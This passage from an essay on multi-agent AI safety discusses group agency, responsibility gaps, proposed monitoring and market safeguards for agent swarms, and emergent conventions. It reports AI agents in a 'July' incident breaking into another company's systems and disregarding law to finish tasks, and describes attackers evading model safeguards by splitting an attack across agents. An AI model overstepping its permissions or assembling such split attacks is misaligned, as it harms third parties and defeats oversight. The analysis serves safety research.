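List thinks that some companies, courts and states meet these conditions. Economists predict what firms will do by treating each firm as a rational agent, and List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. Dennett counts any system that we can reliably predict in this way as an agent, whereas List takes successful prediction only as evidence that the system has the right kind of states.

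People can work together without their group being an agent. Striking workers share an aim and coordinate their actions, but List says that each worker is still the one acting. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent, as long as explaining what the group does requires treating it as one.

A group's views can differ from its members' views because of how the group makes decisions. Suppose three AI agents should release a program only if it works, is legal and is secure. Each agent doubts a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so each would hold the program back. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the group releases the program. List refers to formal results showing that a group's view on a question can't generally be determined from the members' views on that question, and that in extreme cases no member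 shares the group's view.

If an inspector asked each of the three agents whether to release the program, all three would say no, and the inspector would predict the wrong outcome. With all nine votes and the voting rule, the inspector could predict it correctly without attributing any beliefs to the group. So the group's view is still determined by its parts and how they are connected. Treating the group as an agent becomes useful when there are too many votes to follow, or when the group could switch to another voting rule and still reach the same result.

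List describes companies and similar groups as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. A group of language-model agents runs on both. The groups that agreed on meaningless letters don't meet List and Pettit's conditions, because they had no state that represented agreement as a goal. The July agents come closer, because they shared a record of their discoveries, which could play the role of beliefs, and acted on it. But their goal may have existed only in the individual agents, in which case they were more like strikers than a company.

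### Responsibility when nobody intended the harm

Saying that "the swarm did it" could let people escape blame, but List replies that refusing to blame a group can have the same effect. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been careless at every level, but no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap and argues that holding the company itself responsible could have closed it.

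On List's account, blaming a group doesn't excuse its members. People remain responsible if they knowingly carried out what the group did, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it. The same goes for the people who operate, own, regulate or build an AI system. List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to act morally or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral AI is too strict, because such AI is hard to build and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality.

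Predicting a group's behaviour and assigning blame for it are separate tasks. Someone who assumed that a careless ferry company wanted to save time might have predicted how it would behave, but still wouldn't have known which managers to blame.

### Protecting against groups or fixing single models

An AI system that can do any task people routinely do is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Most safety research assumes that AGI would be a single system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of many less general agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find the news and company filings, another could extract the figures, and a third could analyse the trends. An agent that assigned this work would be a central controller, but the researchers think a patchwork could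 also arise without one, through agents that find and hire one another.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and regulation from outside. Several of the market rules work like negative feedback. An agent that fills a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee that rises with the amount of repetition. Automatic brakes would slow or stop trading if the number of transactions suddenly jumped. Before taking on a risky task, an agent would deposit money, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or carelessly. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, so people could trace a harmful result through a chain of agents.

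None of these rules depends on knowing what goal the group has, or whether it has one. A brake that responds to the number of transactions works the same way whether agents are conspiring or have started a price spiral by accident. Overseers can therefore treat the group as the unit of safety without attributing a goal to it. For monitoring, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that stay closely connected. That would reveal what a cluster can do, but overseers would also want to predict how it will respond when they intervene, and attributing a goal to it might help with that.

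The proposal has drawbacks, as the researchers acknowledge. A market of agents is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets it do so can also let it cause harm. Agents could make more requests than human checkers can handle. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, focus mainly on this last problem. They imagine a hundred fishing captains who hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. Next time, more captains will be tempted to ignore the warning. Human captains face fines and damage to their reputations, but AI agents mostly don't. Bariach and Law call populations of agents "unruly swarms" when their joint behaviour can't be predicted from each agent's alignment. They want as much investment in the agents'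 shared environment as in the agents.

Attributing a goal to the fishing fleet would not help much. "The fleet wants to catch fish" fits ten boats and "the fleet wants to protect whales" fits ninety, but neither lets us predict that the proportions will change. For that we need to know what each captain gains by ignoring the warning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A shared goal is most useful for predicting collusion, in which agents cooperate in a way that harms others. In a conflict, the agents' separate goals matter more. Agents that miscoordinate may fail to achieve a goal they all share.

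Others think safety research should concentrate on the individual model. According to a forum comment titled *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, each of the July agents cared more about its task than about whether it broke the law or caused damage, and being in a group did not contribute to this. By contrast, Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of safe agents is often not safe. One of Anderson's examples is a hacking group that got around safeguards by dividing an attack into pieces and giving them to separate agents. A model that refuses to carry out a whole attack may have no reason to refuse one harmless-looking piece of it.

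Researchers could test the two views of July in a closed simulation. If the comment is right, a single agent with the same task, tools and opportunities should also be willing to break into another company's systems. If the group was responsible, agents should break the rules more often when they can read one another's messages. The result could also be mixed, with agents willing to break rules alone but needing the group to succeed.

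Security problems may have been an important cause of the incident. Rao describes a dispute between people who see it as the beginning of a machine civilisation and people who see an ordinary failure, with badly isolated software, exposed passwords and excessive permissions. Fixing those weaknesses would help whichever side is right. The dispute matters more for predicting what happens afterwards, because a group that is pursuing a goal will look for another weakness once someone fixes the first.

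Few people argue for protecting only one level. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent in their market to be aligned individually, and Bariach and Law call the training of safe agents essential. They disagree with the individual view mostly about whether making each agent safe is enough, and the hacking example is good evidence that it isn't.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Even well-behaved agents can produce rules that nobody chose. Baronchelli, who writes as baronca and helped run the naming-game experiments, considers what will happen when people routinely send agents to buy, sell and negotiate for them. A deal binds the person who authorised an agent to make it, but nobody authorises the usual prices and standard terms that thousands of agents settle on as they make deals.

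People represented by weaker agents may not notice that they get worse deals. Baronchelli describes an experiment at Anthropic in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of being represented by a stronger or a weaker model. Those with the stronger model got better prices. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet both groups rated their deals almost equally fair, since employees with the weaker model could not see what a better agent would have got for them.

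Thomas Hobbes thought that people could escape disorder only by giving power to a single ruler. Baronchelli instead expects a few large platforms to each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms. He prefers an arrangement like existing markets, where different institutions hold different powers. As a practical test of such an arrangement, he proposes asking whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put things right. In the case of the $23 million textbook, either bookseller could have put things right by changing one number, but in a market with thousands of agents, there may be no single participant who could do so.
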